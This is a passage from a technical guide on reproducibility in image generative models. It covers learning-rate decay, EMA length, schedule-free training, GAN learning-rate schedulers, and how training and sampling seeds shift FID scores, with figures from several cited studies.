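Here θ(τ) denotes the network's weights at step τ. The random initial weights contribute nothing to the average, and doubling the length of the run doubles how far back the average extends. Karras and colleagues express the average's length as the standard deviation of the averaging profile divided by the training time, so a γ of 6.94 gives a length of 10%. By the same measure, DiT's average with β = 0.9999 has a length of about 2.5% after 400,000 steps and 0.14% after 7 million.

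Reconstructing an average afterwards takes five steps:

1. During training, the program keeps two running averages with lengths of 5% and 10%.
2. Every 4,096 steps it saves both. A run of about a million steps leaves 256 pairs.
3. After training, the researcher picks a target length, say 13%. This fixes how much the weights from each step should count.
4. Each saved average is a known mixture of the weights up to that point. A least-squares fit finds the multipliers that make the saved mixtures add up as closely as possible to the target mixture.
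5. The researcher adds up the saved networks with those multipliers, and the result is very nearly the network that a 13% average would have produced.

A few dozen saved pairs are enough, without retraining. Karras and colleagues estimated that some of their plots, which took a GPU-month, would otherwise have taken a thousand GPU-years.

They then varied t_ref, the step at which their inverse-square-root decay begins, and found that 70,000 worked best. When they re-tuned the EMA length for each run, every t_ref from 30,000 to 160,000 gave an FID within 10% of the best. When they fixed the EMA length at 13%, FID worsened by up to 72% across the settings they tested. For their small model, which scored 2.56, a 10% increase would give an FID of 2.8 and a 72% increase would give 4.4.

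Much of the apparent sensitivity to the decay setting is probably a mismatch between the decay and the EMA length. According to a rough rule, reported as anecdotal, the best EMA length was proportional to 1 ÷ (η₀² × t_ref). Doubling t_ref therefore roughly halves the best length, so a length of 13% is then about twice as long as it should be.

The best EMA length also depended on guidance. The small model had its best FID at a length of 13% without guidance and at about 2% with a guidance strength of 1.4. If a team chose its baseline's EMA length for unguided scores, the baseline could look bad in a guided comparison for that reason alone. Trying dozens of lengths and reporting the lowest FID is also a form of checkpoint selection and has the same bias. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same search, and the final FID should be computed on newly generated images.

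In their 2023 work, Karras and colleagues also found a hidden form of decay. Their network normalized its weights before using them, so only the direction of each weight vector mattered. Every update made the vector a little longer, and a longer vector turns less under an update of the same size. Each step therefore had less effect as training went on, even though the learning rate was set to a constant. When they held the weight vectors at a fixed length, a constant rate no longer brought the network to a good solution, and they had to add an explicit decay. Together, the two changes improved the FID from 3.75 to 3.02.

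### When to start the decay

Hu and colleagues tested the timing of decay on SiT-XL/2 with REPA, a model of the size that image papers now use, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. They trained it at a constant rate of 0.0001 with an EMA of 0.9999. From each of five checkpoints, at steps 280,000 to 360,000, they started a separate branch that lowered the rate from 0.0001 to 0.000001 along a cosine over 40,000 steps. They compared the end of each branch with the constant-rate run at the same step, and also trained a schedule-free model from scratch.

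The FIDs below use 5,000 generated images instead of the usual 50,000. Fewer images give higher scores, so these FIDs are comparable only with each other.

| Final step | Constant, no EMA | Decay, no EMA | Constant + EMA | Decay + EMA | Schedule-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 13.73 | 9.71 | 9.50 | 9.36 | 9.37 |
| 340,000 | 13.82 | 9.52 | 9.42 | 9.23 | 9.29 |
| 360,000 | 11.58 | 9.61 | 9.27 | 9.32 | 9.19 |
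| 380,000 | 11.08 | 9.57 | 9.23 | 9.18 | 9.12 |
| 400,000 | 11.15 | 9.49 | 9.21 | 9.12 | 9.05 |

Without EMA, decay lowers the FID by 14% to 31%. With EMA, decay lowers it by 0.5% to 2% at four of the five starting points and raises it by 0.5% at the other, the branch that ran from 320,000 to 360,000 steps. So EMA already provides most of the benefit of decay for this model. A paper that compares late decay with a constant rate, scoring both models without EMA, could report a very large gain that would nearly vanish if both were scored with EMA.

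The schedule-free model beat the constant-rate model with EMA at all five checkpoints. Its ranking against the model with decay and EMA depended on the checkpoint. The model with decay was ahead at 320,000 and 340,000 steps, and the schedule-free model was ahead at the other three.

The single loss and some of the gains may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues repeated only the sampling, using three seeds for each score. All five decay branches come from one training run, and the schedule-free scores come from one other run. The branches share their early history with the run they are compared against, which removes some of the random variation. Still, the 1.3% spread that Dufour and colleagues measured between retrained copies of another SiT model is about as large as most of the gaps in the last three columns. Five checkpoints from one schedule-free run also tend to be good or bad together,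 so they aren't five separate wins.

The gap at the end of the longer run is harder to attribute to chance. After 800,000 steps, and now with 50,000 images, the schedule-free model had an FID of 1.87 and the constant-rate model with EMA had 2.08, a difference of about 10%. The Inception Score also favoured schedule-free, 272.7 to 265.6. However, each method was again trained only once, and at 800,000 steps Hu and colleagues compared schedule-free only with the constant rate, not with a decayed version. The batch size was 128, so 800,000 steps are 80 epochs. The standard recipe uses a batch size of 256. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, so any method that suppresses noise should gain more at 128 than at 256.

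Hu and colleagues also ruled out the higher learning rate alone as the explanation. Their schedule-free model used a rate of 0.0004, four times the baseline's. When they trained the ordinary optimizer at 0.0004, the run broke down after about 219,000 steps.

Decay also seems to leave a model unable to improve further. After the decay from 360,000 to 400,000 steps, training continued for 5,000 more steps at the final, tiny rate. The averaged model's loss rose very slightly, from 0.43691 to 0.43699, while the loss of both the constant-rate and schedule-free models kept falling. A table that compares a decayed model with a snapshot of a run still in progress is therefore comparing a finished model with one that may still improve.

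The benchmark by Bolatov and colleagues compared schedule-free AdamW with six other optimizers on four diffusion tasks. Each optimizer got the same search for good settings, then three full training runs with different seeds. On text8, which is character-level Wikipedia text with a 27-symbol alphabet, the runs lasted 30,000 steps, and the learning rates of the other six optimizers decayed over the last 6,000. Schedule-free AdamW had the best score at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500, but by the end all six had passed it, and it finished last by a wide margin.

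A team that stopped the text8 comparison at step 24,000 would have ranked schedule-free first of seven, but by step 30,000 it was seventh. It also ended last on a task of generating small molecules, after leading from step 3,750 to step 21,250. On CelebA face images, its final FID was 15.3, against 6.9 for ordinary AdamW.

Schaipp found a milder version of this problem on fluid flow. Schedule-free was ahead of AdamW early in training but slightly behind at the end, and its generated flows looked worse than expected from its loss. Adding a linear decay at the end improved the flows in at least some settings, which suggests that the missing decay was part of the problem.

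These findings conflict with Hu and colleagues' result, as they themselves discuss, and nobody has yet isolated the reason. Their network has 675 million weights, while those in the benchmark have between 17 and 137 million, and three of the four benchmark tasks involve text or molecules. The baselines differ too, since every one in the benchmark had a late decay, while the main one in Hu and colleagues' study had a constant rate. The benchmark has the stronger design, with repeated training and equal tuning, but only Hu and colleagues have evidence at the scale and on the data that most image papers use. For a new image model, the safest course is to try both a late decay with EMA and schedule-free training, and to do the same for the baseline.

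### Rules that another team can follow

Some teams set the decay by watching the training. Berthelot, Schumm and Metz (2017), in *BEGAN*, trained a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They defined a measure of convergence:

M = E(real) + |γ·E(real) − E(generated)|

"BEGAN: Boundary Equilibrium Generative Adversarial Networks" reports an initial learning rate of 0.0001, which was halved whenever the model's convergence measure stalled. That measure is E(real) + |γE(real) − E(generated)|, where E is the error the discriminator makes when it rebuilds an image, and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that controls how varied the generated images are.

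Berthelot and colleagues give an exact formula for M but don't define a stall. The batches usually held only 16 images, so M fluctuates from step to step. Anyone applying the rule has to decide how many batches to average over, how long to wait without improvement, and how small an improvement counts as none. Two careful teams could easily make the first cut many thousands of steps apart. The paper also doesn't report how many cuts the original runs made, so there is no way to check which team came closer to the original schedule.

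*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) introduces an optimizer called Fromage and compares it with two standard ones on several tasks, including a GAN that generates CIFAR-10 images. In the main text they write only that they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten when the loss plateaued, but the appendix specifies 120 epochs at a batch size of 256, with the rate divided by 10 at epoch 100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the cut comes after roughly 19,500 of 23,400 steps.

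The learning rate decayed at epoch 100 for Fromage, Adam and plain gradient descent, so none of them gained an advantage from a different schedule. Anyone can repeat this schedule, although "at epoch 100" could mean the start or the end of that epoch, a difference of under 200 steps. The FIDs were 16 for Fromage, 24 for Adam and 34 for plain gradient descent.

A schedule can respond to the training and still be exact. Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023), in *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, designed one for GANs. It deals with the balance between the two networks, which is a separate problem from the noise floor. In a perfect GAN the discriminator outputs ½ for every image, and its loss is then log 4, about 1.39. A higher loss means the discriminator is falling behind, and a lower loss means it is winning too easily. With x as the distance between the current loss and the ideal one, the scheduler multiplies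 the discriminator's learning rate by

- the smaller of 2^(x/0.139) and 2, if the loss is too high
- the larger of 0.1^(x/0.139) and 0.1, if the loss is too low

The 0.139 is a tenth of the ideal loss. For example, a discriminator loss of 1.32 is about half that amount below the ideal, so the discriminator's learning rate drops to around 32% of its base value. The scheduler updates this rate at every step, using a moving average of the loss with β = 0.95, and keeps the generator's rate constant. The discriminator's rate goes up as well as down and will follow a different curve in each run, but the rule is still fully repeatable because all its constants are public.

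Hazimeh and Ponomareva trained more than 25,000 small GANs to test the scheduler, with three versions of the GAN loss. After tuning, they retrained each winning setting with 100 training seeds. These are the average FIDs on their two harder data sets:

| GAN loss | CIFAR-10, fixed rate | CIFAR-10, scheduler | CelebA, fixed rate | CelebA, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 42.1 | 41.1 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
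| Least-squares | 68.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 14.5 |
| Wasserstein | 49.9 | 41.8 | 23.4 | 17.1 |

The least-squares GAN came last on both data sets with a fixed rate and first with the scheduler. Its lead over the non-saturating GAN was too small to mean much on CIFAR-10, but well outside the error on CelebA. The least-squares GAN's poor averages at a fixed rate came largely from a few runs that failed badly, and the scheduler prevented those failures. The Wasserstein GAN's runs varied little with or without the scheduler, but the scheduler improved its results on CelebA by 27%.

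On CelebA, a GAN with the scheduler also needed about a tenth as many tuning trials to match one without it. Hazimeh and Ponomareva compared the scheduler with ordinary decay, in which the rate only goes down, and again the scheduler gave better FIDs with less tuning. The networks were small, and the scheduler's default settings came from a few trials on handwritten digits, so a large modern GAN might need different ones.

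### What to write down

A schedule is repeatable if a stranger can work out the learning rate at every step. For a fixed schedule, that takes:

- the optimizer and its highest learning rate, for each network if there are two
- the length and shape of any warm-up
- the formula for the decay, with its start, its end and its final rate or factor
- the batch size, and whether the program changes the rate every step or every epoch
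- the planned length of the run and the step of the checkpoint that the team scored
- the EMA setting, and whether the team chose it before or after looking at scores

If a rule cuts the learning rate when progress stalls, a paper should also report the quantity the rule monitors, how that quantity is smoothed, the waiting time before a cut and the smallest change that counts as an improvement. Publishing the steps at which the cuts happened lets another team copy them if its own run stalls at a different point.

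Two sentences are enough to report the decay and related settings, as this description of one of Hu and colleagues' branches shows. AdamW ran at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for 360,000 steps with no warm-up, followed by a cosine decay to 0.000001 over 40,000 steps. The batch size was 128, and the EMA weights (β = 0.9999) were scored at step 400,000. A plot of the learning rate against the step would do nearly as well.

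In a comparison, both models' learning-rate schedules should follow the same rule, such as a linear decay over the last 20% of each run. If the baseline's published recipe has a constant rate and the new model has a decay, either the baseline needs a decay or the new model needs a score without one. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the second option takes little extra compute when both models use EMA, because the new model's run already has a constant rate until the decay begins.

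### Finding a decay that nobody mentioned

Cutting the learning rate at a milestone usually makes a nearly flat loss or FID curve drop sharply, then flatten again at a lower level. The curve also becomes smoother, because smaller steps cause smaller fluctuations. An EMA makes both signs harder to see, since the averaged weights take thousands of steps to catch up with a change. Under a late cosine or linear decay, the change is more gradual, and a curve that was levelling off starts to fall again towards the end of the run. In Bolatov and colleagues' text8 curves, six lines turn down in the last fifth of training, while the line without a schedule does not.

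A cosine decay over the whole run is the hardest to spot because the learning rate never changes abruptly. The usual hint is that the FID curve becomes very smooth and flat just as the run ends. Plotting only a few FID measurements or leaving out the last part of training can hide any of these shapes.

A kink can also come from a change in the loss, batch size or guidance strength. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned off the REPA terms at epoch 50. In Bolatov and colleagues' news-text task, the training objective changes halfway through, and one of the seven optimizers broke down at that point on two of its three seeds.

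If the team released several checkpoints, the weights give stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues measured the straight-line distance their model's weights moved in 1,000 steps. It was about 68 at the constant rate and about 0.85 after the decay, some 80 times less. Anyone with two pairs of nearby checkpoints, one pair from the middle of a run and one from the end, can make the same comparison. It works best with the raw weights, because averaging hides much of the contrast. The averaged weights moved about 12.7 at the constant rate and 1.5 after the decay, only about eight times less.

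The optimizer's saved state, if a team has released it, usually contains the current learning rate. Reading the rate from a few checkpoints recovers the schedule, but it won't reveal the hidden decay that Karras and colleagues found, in which the recorded rate stays constant while the weights slowly grow, so each update changes them proportionally less.

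## Repeating the training with different random seeds

Two copies of the same model, trained for the same number of epochs on the same schedule, can get different scores by chance. Part of this variation comes from the training seed and part from the sampling seed. With only one training run per model, a reader can't tell how much of a half-point gap between two models comes from the method and how much from chance.

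### A grid of scores

The two kinds of luck need separate measurements. A team trains one recipe N times with different training seeds. Each finished model then generates K sets of images with different sampling seeds, and the team computes the FID of every set. Here is an invented grid with N = 3 and K = 3:

| Invented FID scores | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
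| Model 1 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 34.9 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 0.1 |

The within-model standard deviation measures how much the score changes when a fixed model generates new images. It is the standard deviation along each row, averaged over the rows, which is 0.1 here. The between-model standard deviation measures how much the score changes when the team trains the model again. It is the standard deviation of the row means (34.2, 34.8 and 35.2), which is 0.5. Dividing each by the mean FID gives coefficients of variation of 0.3% and 1.4%. These percentages make it possible to compare the variation of a model that scores 35 with that of one that scores 7.

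The between-model standard deviation also includes a little sampling noise, because each row mean averages only K scores. Its square is roughly the true training variance plus the within-model variance divided by K, so with ten sets per model the added noise is usually negligible.

### Twenty-five copies of one model

Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2 for 400,000 steps each on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, changing only the training seed. Each copy generated ten sets of 50,000 images without guidance, which gave 250 FID scores. Their sampler adds no randomness, so each copy's ten sets differed only in their starting noise.

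The mean FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.438 (1.26% of the mean) between models and 0.137 (0.4%) within a model, so retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model. The 25 models' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The best single score was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69, a gap of 2.1 points between models trained with the same recipe.

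The published FID of about 33.0 for SiT-B/2 at this training length is lower than all 250 of these scores and nearly four standard deviations below their mean, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. A different sampler or different scoring software probably accounts for most of the difference.

The grid also shows why generating more images can't replace retraining. Suppose a team trains N models, scores K sets from each and averages everything. The variance of that average is

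(training variance ÷ N) + (within-model variance ÷ (N × K))

Raising K shrinks only the second term. With Dufour and colleagues' numbers, the typical error of the average comes out as follows:

| Training runs | Sets per model | Images generated | Typical error in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 500,000 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,000,000 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 250,000 | 0.20 |
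| 10 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.14 |

Scoring a hundred sets of images from one model gives a very precise score for that model, but no information about the other models that the recipe could have produced. Scoring one set from each of ten models takes the same number of images as scoring ten sets from one model, and the error is a third as large, but it requires ten times as much training.

### Error bars that leave out the training

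Because generating images takes little compute, many published error bars cover only the variation from sampling. *Learning When to Denoise* (2026), an honestly labelled example, compares a new image model trained for 1 million steps with an older one, SFD-XL, trained for 4 million. Each model was trained once and used to generate three sets of images. Without guidance, the new model scores 2.404 ± 0.038 and SFD-XL scores 2.614 ± 0.014, where lower is better. The variation between training runs that Dufour and colleagues measured is too small to explain this 8% gap. With a form of guidance that uses a weaker version of the model, the scores are 1.023 ± 0.011 and 1.056 ± 0.010. The new model is still ahead in all three sets, but the gap is only 3%, and error bars from one training run of each model can't show whether it would hold in a second run.

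Bootstrapping also doesn't measure how much the FID would change if the model were retrained. *ORCA* (2026) takes the features of 30,000 images from one model, draws 30,000 of them at random with repeats allowed, and recomputes the FID. It does this 100 times and uses the standard deviation of the results as the error bar. This estimates the sampling noise without generating new images.

The size of an error bar doesn't show whether it reflects retraining or only resampling. The sampling-only deviations in *Learning When to Denoise* run from 0.5% to 1.6% of the score, about as large as the whole spread from retraining SiT. The only safe check is the paper's description of its method. "Three seeds" can mean three trained models or three sets of images from one model, and a paper has to make clear which.

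Some error bars measure seed variation over only part of the training. Zhao and colleagues ran each of their DiT-S/2 experiments with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.13 at FIDs around 60, or at most about 0.2%. All the runs continued from the same partly trained model, so the seeds affected only the last stretch of training. The gains were roughly ten times the spread, so the improvement is solid for that starting model, but DiT-S/2 models trained from scratch might not agree so closely.

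### Training noise, initial weights and data order

Dufour and colleagues tested which of the three random choices in training matters most by varying one at a time and fixing the other two. They trained a new set of SiT-B/2 models for each case.

| What varied between runs | Models | Between-model deviation | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added during training | 25 | 0.336 | 77% |
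| Initial weights | 25 | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the images | 24 | 0.221 | 51% |

The shares add up to far more than 100%. The fair test is to add the variances, because variances of independent effects add and standard deviations normally don't. This gives a combined standard deviation of 0.50, still 14% more than the 0.44 that Dufour and colleagues measured when everything varied.

If the random choices interact, we would expect their separate effects to add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose two coins decide a score, which is 35 if they match and 34 if they don't. Flipping either coin alone gives 34 or 35 with equal probability, and so does flipping both. Each coin alone produces the whole spread, so adding the two effects counts it twice. Similarly, a set of initial weights may do well with one order of images and badly with another.

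Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of image order and training noise, and trained a model for nearly all of the 150 combinations. Averaged over the pairings, the ten sets of weights scored between 34.49 and 35.27. The best set came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in 8. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.41. Some initial weights are therefore somewhat better than others, but a set that does well with one data order may not do well with another.

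The order of the three causes is less certain than the table suggests. A standard deviation from 25 models has a margin of error of about 14%, so the order of 0.336 and 0.294 could easily be reversed. In another experiment, they fixed the initial weights and varied both the noise and the image order. This gave 59% of the full spread, less than the 77% from varying the noise alone. Adding a second source of randomness can't reduce the spread on average, so the difference must come from having few runs or from the particular values they happened to fix. The same order appeared with several other quality scores, but they computed those scores on the same networks, so this isn't independent confirmation.

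According to the main text, most of the runs that differed only in image order scored almost the same and a few scored much worse, but the appendix describes an even spread without outliers. Twenty-four runs are too few to tell which description is right.

The last control fixed all three choices. Even then, two runs on several processors don't match exactly, because the processors add up their results in varying order and round each sum. Over 400,000 steps these tiny differences grew until the weights of the 24 copies typically differed by 5% to 6%, and those of one copy by 33%. The FID hardly changed, with a deviation between models of 0.047, and sampling noise alone can cause nearly that much variation in an average of ten scores. A rerun with the original seeds should therefore give nearly the same score, even though the network will be measurably different.

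### Larger models and longer runs

Dufour and colleagues then trained SiT models of four sizes for 2 million steps, with 19 to 25 usable runs per size. They scored each run every 100,000 steps.

| Model | Mean FID at 200,000 steps | Between-model deviation | Mean FID at 2 million steps | Between-model deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S/2 | 71.2 | 0.75 (1.06%) | 41.1 | 0.31 (0.74%) |
| SiT-B/2 | 46.2 | 0.48 (1.05%) | 23.3 | 0.29 (1.24%) |
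| SiT-L/2 | 28.9 | 0.43 (1.48%) | 14.8 | 0.25 (1.72%) |
| SiT-XL/2 | 27.5 | 0.44 (1.61%) | 14.5 | 0.20 (1.42%) |

As the models improve, the spread in FID points shrinks roughly in proportion to the FID, so neither a larger model nor a longer run made a single score more reliable in relative terms. Over all 76 combinations of size and checkpoint, the coefficient of variation ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. At 2 million steps, the smallest model had the smallest relative spread and the second-largest model had the largest.

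Dufour and colleagues' explanation is that the program draws fresh noise for every batch, so training stays random throughout. That is plausible, but they did not test whether lowering the learning rate near the end of a run narrows the spread between seeds. Their experiments varied only the guidance, the training length, the model size and the learning rate itself. A late decay might narrow the spread because it reduces the random movement of the weights, but it would not affect differences that had become fixed earlier in training.

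The percentages may also be slightly too low. The plan was 25 runs per size, but the final table has only 19 for the smallest model. If the missing runs failed, the band describes only the successful ones.

Training several seeds briefly and continuing only the best one would save a lot of compute if early rankings predicted final ones. Dufour and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking of the seeds at 200,000 steps had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.61 with the ranking at 2 million, depending on model size. For the ranking at 1.1 million steps, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.81. They compare choosing early to picking nearly at random, which is a bit strong for correlations of this size, but the early leader is clearly a poor guide to the final one.

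### How much training a lucky seed saves

FID curves are fairly flat late in a run, so small differences in FID can correspond to large differences in training length. For each model size, Dufour and colleagues found the first checkpoint at which the luckiest seed matched the unluckiest seed's score at 2 million steps. For SiT-XL/2 that was 1 million steps, so the luckiest seed needed half as much training, a factor of 2.0. The factor was 1.82 for SiT-L/2 and 1.25 for the two smaller models. A table in their appendix instead gives 1.82 for SiT-XL/2 and 1.18 for SiT-B/2, each a difference of one checkpoint from the main text.

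Nobody can use this to save compute, since finding the luckiest of about 20 seeds means training all 20. It matters for papers that claim a faster method from a single run. If the new method had a lucky seed and the baseline an unlucky one, a reported speed-up of 1.3 times could be due entirely to chance. However, the factors compare the best and worst of 20 runs. Two runs picked at random typically differ by less than a third of that gap, so most pairs would produce a smaller false speed-up. Speed-ups like the 17.5 times that Yu and colleagues report for REPA are far outside this range, whatever their other problems.

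### Nearly the same images, but a different score

These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding about diffusion models. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave separately trained models the same starting noise and found that they produced nearly the same images. This held for different architectures, training methods and samplers, as long as the sampler added no randomness.

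To measure the effect, they generated 10,000 pairs of images, using two different models and the same starting noise for each pair. A network built to detect copied images rated how alike the two images were, and the reproducibility score was the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.6. Among seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, even the two least similar models scored 0.7. The GANs and variational autoencoders (an older kind of generator that decodes images from a compressed code) they tested were not reproducible in this way.

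According to Zhang and colleagues, a sampler without randomness is a fixed procedure, so two networks that have learned the same thing about removing noise will turn the same starting noise into the same image. When they trained a second model entirely on images from a first, the pair had a reproducibility score of 0.80. Models trained on a small set agree because they have all memorized it, but models trained on a large set agree while producing new images, which suggests that they have learned the same underlying distribution.

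Later theory supports part of this account. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) traces much of the agreement to the averages and covariances of the data, which models trained on different halves of a data set would share. These statistics don't determine the internal code in a generator that learns its own code for images. Two copies can learn rotated versions of the same code and so produce different images from the same input.

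Both findings can be true because Zhang and colleagues compared images one pair at a time, while FID compares the averages and spreads of 50,000 generated images with those of the real ones. A tiny shift in the same direction across every image is nearly invisible in any pair, but it moves the average and can noticeably change FID. In the earlier example with a single feature, a model whose images averaged 11 instead of 10, with the correct standard deviation of 2, had an FID of 1. If a retrained copy places every image 0.01 higher, its FID is 1.01², or about 1.02. The score is 2% worse, although each image has moved by only one two-hundredth of the standard deviation.

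The agreement between models is also imperfect, since a score of 0.7 means that three in ten pairs fall below the similarity threshold. Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 for ImageNet, the data set that Dufour and colleagues used, because its images are more complex.

### Other image and video models

Dufour and colleagues' grid covers one model family (SiT with flow matching), one data set at one resolution, and runs of up to 2 million steps, while published SiT-XL/2 results go up to 7 million. They call the 1.3% figure a target for that combination, not a universal constant. Obtaining it took about 100,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, so few groups will repeat the experiment for another model family.

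Their main results use FID alone, but they also rescored the same networks in other ways. With features from DINOv2, a newer image-recognition network, the ratio of between-model to within-model deviation rose from 3.2 to 4.8. The ratio was only 1.1 for precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones. It was 0.28 for recall, roughly the share of real images that the model could have produced, so generating new images changed recall far more than retraining did. The usual recall formula draws its regions of similarity around the generated images, which change with every sampling seed. Whether retraining matters more than resampling therefore depends on the score.

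Smaller studies of other generators mostly find a similar or larger spread:

- *Midpoint Generative Models* (2026) reports FIDs of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29 from three training runs on CIFAR-10. That is a spread of about 1%, close to SiT's, yet the paper describes it as low sensitivity to the seed.
- *Inflationary Flows* (2024) retrained a diffusion-based model of animal faces from new initial weights. One copy scored 16.41 and two others 15.63 and 15.64, a gap of nearly 5%, while repeated sampling moved each score by under 0.2. This was the method's worst-performing variant, so it may be unusually unstable.
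- *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) retrained a text-to-image model once from new initial weights and got 10.14 instead of 10.11. As the gap was within the sampling noise, the researchers did no further retraining.

The apparent counterexample in *Ambient Dataloops* is weak evidence because it rests on two runs. If that model had the same 1.3% spread as SiT, two of its runs would differ by 0.03 or less about one time in eight.

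Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, the estimate can easily be a fifth of the true value or nearly twice as large. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) shows how having few runs affects a comparison. It tests a new way of turning images into the tokens that an autoregressive model generates one by one. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to train each method with two seeds and to count a gain if it was larger than the gap between either method's own two runs. One model met this rule with a 4.0% lower FID. With a third seed, the average gain grew to 4.9%, but a significance test gave p = 0.17, meaning that a gap this large would turn up fairly often if the methods were equally good. The two-seed rule had been too generous because two runs that happen to be close make a model look stable.

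A few seeds are enough when the difference between methods is large. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) compares ways of generating videos of colliding balls, with three training seeds for each. The error bars were well apart on every measure, so the advantage of generating the video piece by piece doesn't depend on a lucky run. GANs can be harder to judge because some training runs fail outright, as in Hazimeh and Ponomareva's experiments, and three successful runs wouldn't reveal that risk.

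### Classifiers and language models

Concern about seeds predates these image generators. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) adapted the language model BERT to several tasks, training with every combination of a set of initial weights and a set of data orders. Initial weights and data order each caused about the same spread in results, slightly less than the total spread. On the smaller data sets, some combinations failed to train at all.

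Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy typically varied little between seeds, but it was easy to find one that did much better or worse than average. The best and worst seeds differed by close to 2% in accuracy, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Optimal Seeds*. This range grows with the number of seeds. The best and worst of 10,000 normally distributed values are typically nearly eight standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation was probably only about a quarter of a percentage point.

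For classifiers, much of this variation may come from the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that repeated runs differ noticeably on a given test set but hardly at all on the population it is drawn from. This doesn't explain the variation in Dufour and colleagues' FID scores, because the differences between models remained even when they averaged over 500,000 generated images per model.

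Language models are the other large group with repeated training runs. In the main study, *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. The seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were grouped into batches. Training was largely stable, and accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs of the largest model, in which the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy suffered.

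Seeds with similar average accuracy still differed in many individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, to measure how often two seeds chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question. It settled at around 0.5. They also tried to predict a run's final performance from statistics of its weights, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for a reliable forecast. Dufour and colleagues found something similar for early rankings. In both cases, a team has to complete most of the run before it knows how good the seed was.

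Whether the spread between seeds matters depends on the metric. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-weight model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the validation loss. Almost all of that variation came from retraining rather than from the limited size of the validation set. The spread is easier to notice on benchmark questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that the random seed alone can move accuracy by 2% to 4% for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and that gains of around 2% at this scale are often luck. He turned to artificial tasks with unlimited clean data, where differences between architectures are easier to see.

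*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short phase of training on artificial data helps a language model, using three seeds for each approach. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while models trained without this phase differed from one another by 1.6 points on the same test. A paper with one seed could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit. The large gains on two other benchmarks appeared in all three seeds.

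The sources of randomness overlap in language models too, perhaps more than in SiT. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-weight model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when everything varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone produced about 90% of the full spread. These models don't have the training noise that a diffusion loss adds, so the comparison with SiT is only rough.

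Repeating a full-sized run is expensive. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten copies of a model with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 architecture, but most groups can't train even one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to estimate the noise between runs. They trained ten 1-billion-weight models that differed in initial weights and ten that differed in data order, and compared the resulting noise on each benchmark with the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. The two were closely related, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect fit). They therefore use the last checkpoints to estimate the noise without retraining.

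Comparing checkpoints from one run is a sensible way to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but it is riskier as an error bar for a model. The spread across checkpoints can correlate strongly with the spread across seeds without being the same size. The checkpoints also share one history, so they can't show whether the whole run was unusual, like the two that went wrong in *PolyPythias*. The test covered language benchmarks, not FID. In Dufour and colleagues' data, the ranking of seeds at 1.1 million steps still partly matched the ranking at 2 million, so some of the seed's effect on an image model lasts for most of a run, and comparing the last few checkpoints would miss it.

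## Giving every model the same tuning effort

A team that trains a model several times and reports only the best score benefits from a lucky seed. Few researchers do this deliberately. It usually happens during development, when they try several learning rates, change the weight of a loss term, train again and keep the version with the lowest FID. The older model in the same table may get a single run with its published settings. The new model can then score better even if the new idea contributes nothing.

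Hyperparameter search improves a score both by finding settings that suit the model better and by giving it more chances at a lucky run. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds removes the gain from luck but not the gain from better settings, so the model with the larger tuning budget still benefits.

### The best of N equal runs

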